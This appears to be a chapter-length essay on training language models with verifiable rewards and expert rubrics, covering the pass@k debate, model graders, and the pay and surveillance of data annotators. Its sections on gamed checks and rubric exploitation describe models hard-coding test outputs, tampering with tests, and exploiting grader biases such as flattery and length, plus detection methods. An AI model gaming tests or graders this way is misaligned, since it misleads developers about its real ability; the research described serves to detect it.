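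R1 is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it appears. Accuracy on the AIME fell from 77.9% to 59.0% in the version fine-tuned on rewritten examples, but DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples, and that version had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Dev3 reached 78.1% by fine-tuning, largely on solutions that an earlier version had written and that had passed a check. DeepSeek didn't train a model on a comparable number of good human solutions, so its results show that this gain didn't require human solutions, but not that human solutions would have prevented it.

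Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, considers whether computing power could remove the need for annotators. A developer with a few trusted labels and a large unlabelled collection could try every way of labelling the collection, train a model on each, and keep the model that does best on the trusted examples. With two categories and n items there are 2ⁿ labellings, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 items. A machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

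The calculation doesn't rule out cheaper methods, because nobody trains models by blind search and a pretrained model starts with far better guesses. Makrehchi's more useful point is that somebody still has to define the objective and the categories and supply a core of trusted examples. The rules of Go filled this role for AlphaGo Zero, as reference answers did for R1.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

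Researchers dispute whether RLVR creates abilities or selects among existing ones, as tuning seems mostly to have done for InstructGPT. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. When given 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of them than its trained version did. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions already within its reach more often, but also makes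 it lose some rare ones.

A base model given many attempts might reach correct answers only by guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that RLVR then helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest school-mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore can't explain much of the base model's success on those problems, though it may matter more on harder tests. Guessing is also less of a concern in programming, because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by accident.

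Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but explain it differently. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts. If that is its true success rate, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 700 trillion. Further training on this problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few solutions. Most updates in ordinary RLVR are of this kind.

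In Chen and colleagues' training run, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. With ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

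Some of the newly solved "unsolvable" problems may already have been solvable, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The gain from training on failures is harder to explain this way, because it raised the total.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RLVR. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did equally well at every stage, which suggests that the model's internal signals of an error had not changed. But its first-attempt accuracy had risen only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128.

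*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and treats them as new reasoning behaviour. A pattern could also become useful because the model combines old skills in a new way. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that RLVR can teach such combinations, but says it is unclear how far models can learn entirely new skills.

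RLVR seems mostly to make models more reliable on problems they already solve occasionally. It sometimes also enables them to solve new problems, when training concentrates on ones they fail. Go is a misleading comparison because one side wins every game of self-play, so even a beginner gets a training signal. A model gets no signal from mathematics problems it always fails, although *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that those are the problems it most needs to learn from.

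### Gamed checks and missing ones

An exact answer check can still reward bad reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions offered four to eight options, so a model that guessed would be right in two to four of 16 attempts on average. GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning preceded those correct answers. Luck averages out over many problems, but it can distort the reward on any one of them.

Shortcuts in coding tasks can look more deliberate. A program can detect the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem, or it can interfere with the test itself. Hidden and varied tests make this harder, but a more capable model is better at finding gaps in them. Training reinforces exploits as well as real solutions, because both pass the tests.

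Exploits also make progress hard to measure. METR, a research organisation, estimates models' time horizons. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 45 without exploits and passes another 20 by exploiting the scoring. Its success rate is 65% if METR counts the exploits as successes, 45% if it counts them as failures and 56% if it leaves those attempts out. Tasks of this length would be beyond the model's time horizon if exploits counted as failures, but within it under either of the other rules.

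Many tasks have no reliable automatic check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it is difficult to determine automatically whether a proof is correct, and it says a dependable reward is also hard to build for writing. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* similarly contrasts mathematics, where an answer can be verified, with readers' preferences, which are subjective. In the shop's refund message, a program can check that the reply promises the money within five days, but not whether a customer who has paid twice will find the apology sincere.

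## Rubrics written by experts and applied by models

A program can't judge the shop's apology, but the shop could write down what a good refund message does: it confirms the double payment, gives a date for the refund and doesn't blame the customer. Researchers call this list a rubric. A second model can grade each reply against the rubric, and the grade can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model can reuse the same rubric as often as training requires, so people only need to write it once.

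In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in medicine and science. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data.

### One question and four criteria

One of their medical questions concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood has become dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer starts from his base deficit, a measure of how much base his blood lacks, and calculates the full correction in milliequivalents (mEq):

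40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq

It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric for this question has seven criteria, and the table applies four of them to two invented replies. Reply A does the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. Reply B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
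|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that a reply meets, divided by the total weight:

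reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the grading model decides that the reply meets it and 0 if not. Reply A gets 1.3/3.0, or 0.43, and Reply B gets 1.7/3.0, or 0.57. A rubric with a single criterion, such as "the final answer is 12", gives the same kind of reward that DeepSeek used for mathematics.

Reply A recommends five times the right dose but still gets 43% of the marks, because the marks are added together and those for good arithmetic offset the dangerous advice. Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, so training would make Reply A more likely if the other replies to the question averaged less than 43%.

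They also tried giving the grading model the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. The grader can then treat the wrong dose as decisive. This version did best overall, but the single score doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria.

Models rather than experts wrote these rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, wrote the science ones, working from reference answers to about 20,000 questions in each field. A mistake in the question or the reference answer can therefore end up in the rubric. For example, the patient's blood has a pH of 7.05 and a bicarbonate level of 5 mEq per litre, from which a standard formula gives a base deficit of about 23, but the rubric uses 40. Another of the seven criteria requires the reply to show that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780, so a reply that questioned the 40 would risk losing marks.

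### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested its medical replies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, and its answers to science questions on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. They also trained comparison models on scores from 1 to 10 that the same grader gave without a rubric. The best rubric method outperformed these models by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms.

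GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench replies, so some of the larger gain may come from learning which replies this grader scores highly. The smaller gain is more trustworthy because the multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, which made it possible to compare model-written rubrics with the clinicians' own:

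| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from showing the grader a good answer. Turning that answer into criteria added about 4 points, while criteria that a model wrote without seeing the answer did no better than simply comparing responses with it. The clinicians' criteria gave no advantage over the model's, even though clinicians had also written the criteria for the test. The 1.1-point difference between the two sets means little, because what appears to be the same setup as the 35.9% run scored 37.2% in another comparison.

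In this experiment, experts helped mainly by writing good answers, from which a model could work out the criteria. Imitating expert answers directly gave the worst result in the table, which fits the summarisation experiments, where models learned more from judgements than from examples.

Longer rubrics helped. The score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as being concise and correct, did worse than using criteria specific to each question.

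### From judging replies to writing principles

Anthropic had already replaced some of its annotators' judgements with written standards in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm, which they called a constitution. Training then had two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the rewritten answers.
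2. A model picks the less harmful of two replies according to a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

People still wrote the principles and many of the harmful requests, and annotators still made all the helpfulness comparisons. The principles also leave more to the model than a rubric does. The bicarbonate rubric specifies a dose, whereas "Choose the less harmful reply" applies to any request and the model has to rely on what it learned from human text to decide what counts as harm.

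In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback, using the same Reddit posts as the 2020 summarisation study. They trained one policy on annotators' choices between summaries and another on a language model's choices. People preferred the human-feedback policy's summaries to those of an imitation-trained model 73% of the time, and the AI-feedback policy's 71% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labelling model's choices depended partly on which summary came first, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders. People still wrote the posts and example summaries and judged the finished policies. Language models were already good at writing short summaries, so the result may not carry over to judgements that are hard for a model.

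In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The resulting set of rules, called a constitution, shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias.

The public supplied the content here, but the researchers merged similar proposals and turned them into principles that a model could apply. Coyne argues that annotators can have real authority if the designers consent to it and then stay at arm's length. Designers who edit the public's wording are not at arm's length, even if the editing is necessary.

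### What can be written down

Mistakes are easier to find in a rubric than in a reward model, because people can read a rubric, whereas a reward model's mistakes are somewhere among billions of parameters. For example, one of the published science rubrics has a criterion with a weight of −1 which says that the answer "must not" make a certain false assumption about solubility. Read literally, this deducts a point from every answer that avoids the error. Gunjal and colleagues' weighted-sum training avoided the problem because it replaced the individual weights with a fixed positive weight for each category.

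Rubrics are also easier to correct and reuse than comparisons. If medical advice changes, a developer can edit one line and grade all the old replies again. Whoever writes a rubric must make choices that averaging conceals, such as which of the psychiatrists' two standards for disclosing an AI's limits should apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, adds that rubrics can supplement automatic checks. It cites work in which criteria penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that checking the final answer would miss.

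But some expertise is hard to put into words. Coyne quotes an earlier description of RLHF as suited to intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate." A backflip is one example, and humour is another. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, describes an advertisement for an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers. Applicants had to be able to explain jokes in clear, logical language, and many people can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to explain them that way.

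Any quality the expert leaves out of the rubric has a weight of zero, so training may worsen it to raise the score on other criteria. For example, a model may learn to make a joke less funny so that it meets a criterion about current slang.

### Do models and experts grade alike?

Even experts with the same written criteria often reach different verdicts. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians per case decided whether a model's reply met each criterion. On 911 items with identical wording, they agreed 75.6% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved, is

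(0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.512

The two physicians' total scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where meeting every positive criterion gives a score of 1. That is larger than the gap between Replies A and B.

Model graders agree with human experts fairly close to as well as the experts agree with each other. On English cases from HealthBench, the models scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians on balanced F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on a similar measure for three leading models, which is within the range for human graders. The two studies used different data, so the higher figures in the second don't show that its graders were better.

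*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) tested rubrics written by a model. Rankings of AI-generated clinical notes based on these rubrics agreed with clinicians' rankings about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, with a median Kendall's tau of 0.42–0.46, compared with 0.38–0.43 between clinicians. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rankings put 71% of pairs in the same order, so agreement between clinicians was itself rather modest.

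Averages can also hide criteria that a model grades badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model graders with clinicians. The best grader reproduced the human ratings on only some of the 11 criteria, and combining several graders helped little. The paper recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

Equal agreement doesn't make a model and a physician equally safe to train against. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as a sum:

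score = true quality + bias + random error

A policy can raise its reward by appealing to the grading model's bias. The paper's examples are a preference for long replies, flattery and assurances that the reply is correct. The biases of a hundred physicians would probably vary, but a single grading model applies the same ones to every reply in the training run.

### Meeting the letter of a rubric

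Researchers look for this kind of exploitation by grading the same replies with two different models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training grader and a stronger model from another family grade the policy's replies every 20 steps, then measures the share of criteria that only the training grader accepts. If that share grows while the reward rises, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training grader.

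*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three leading models for the second opinion and counts a criterion as met only if all three mark it as met. If each model correctly marks a criterion that a reply has met 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three do so only 73% of the time. Some gap between the training grader and the panel would therefore appear even before training, so only a widening gap suggests exploitation.

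A second grader using the same rubric can't catch mistakes the rubric doesn't cover. If a reply meets all four bicarbonate criteria but then advises repeating the dose every hour without a blood test, both graders would give it full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites studies from the same year which found that policies met a rubric's criteria while the overall quality of their replies fell, and that policies exploited the grading model's biases.

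*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. Leaving criteria out can't supply one that nobody wrote, and a grader that favours long replies may still do so on the criteria that remain. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty rubrics before reinforcement learning starts. The two methods can work together, but neither guarantees that the list covers everything that matters.

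### From piecework to expert contracts

The people who labelled ImageNet were paid per task on Mechanical Turk. Kotaro Hara and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median worker there made about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time spent looking for tasks. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Their employer, Sama, had contracts with OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for harmful text.

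Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI now recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals. According to Dzieza, these experts write a request, an ideal answer and a detailed rubric, or check rubrics others have written. Clients often want only tasks that current models fail, so the experts also have to find such tasks. Some teams spend days writing emails and financial forecasts for an imaginary company in which others can test a model.

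The best advertised rates are far higher than before. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports up to $250 for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet. Pay still depends heavily on location. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier offers American doctors up to $180 an hour and people working in Tagalog in the Philippines up to $7.50.

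Investors valued Surge at $25 billion and Mercor at $10 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor claimed an average rate of $86 an hour on its website, Fortune (2026) reported in January. By August the company said it was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that it has 30,000 of them. That is about $133 each per day, or roughly an hour and a half at the average rate. Some contractors want only part-time work, but the hourly rate alone is a poor guide to what they earn.

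Work can also stop without warning. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, one of whom was saving for a deposit on a flat when Mercor paused her project after two days and then cancelled it. A similar later project paid $8 an hour less and also required workers to make the model fail. Bianet describes a contractor whose hours fell from 20 a week to three in her final two weeks, after the project had tripled its workforce. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing the screen, unpaid.

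Posada says that Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately and for any reason, and that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, used the same wording in 2021. Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024. Scale AI said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers had never received it.

Employers also monitor the work closely. Mercor's contractors install software that times them to the second, and Dzieza reports that the company may deduct time that the software classifies as unproductive. Mercor says it needs the software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI in four countries. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record their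 keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale AI did not immediately comment. The company has also agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but denies breaking the law.

These conditions can affect the workers and also the quality of the data. Stiennon and colleagues avoided rewarding speed, but a researcher who studied Outlier says it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone working all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task.

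### When annotators ask a model

Some annotators save time by having a model do the work. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked a small group of Mechanical Turk workers to shorten medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Data companies forbid this, but a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors doing it.

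Tight deadlines make it more tempting for experts to use chatbots for this work. A retail expert in Dzieza's feature had to write requests that a model couldn't answer, and her time for each one fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and rewrite it if it did.

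Using a model doesn't always spoil the data. Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics worked as well as the clinicians' when the model had a good reference answer. An expert who corrects a model's draft may also produce a better rubric than one who starts from scratch in a hurry. The harm comes when a developer pays for an expert's judgement but gets only a model's, because nobody added expert knowledge to the rubric.

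It also makes tests of model graders less reliable. Suppose a grader agrees with careful physicians on 75% of criteria, and a fifth of the physicians secretly copy its verdicts. Measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100%, or 80%. The grader would appear more accurate even though its verdicts had not changed.
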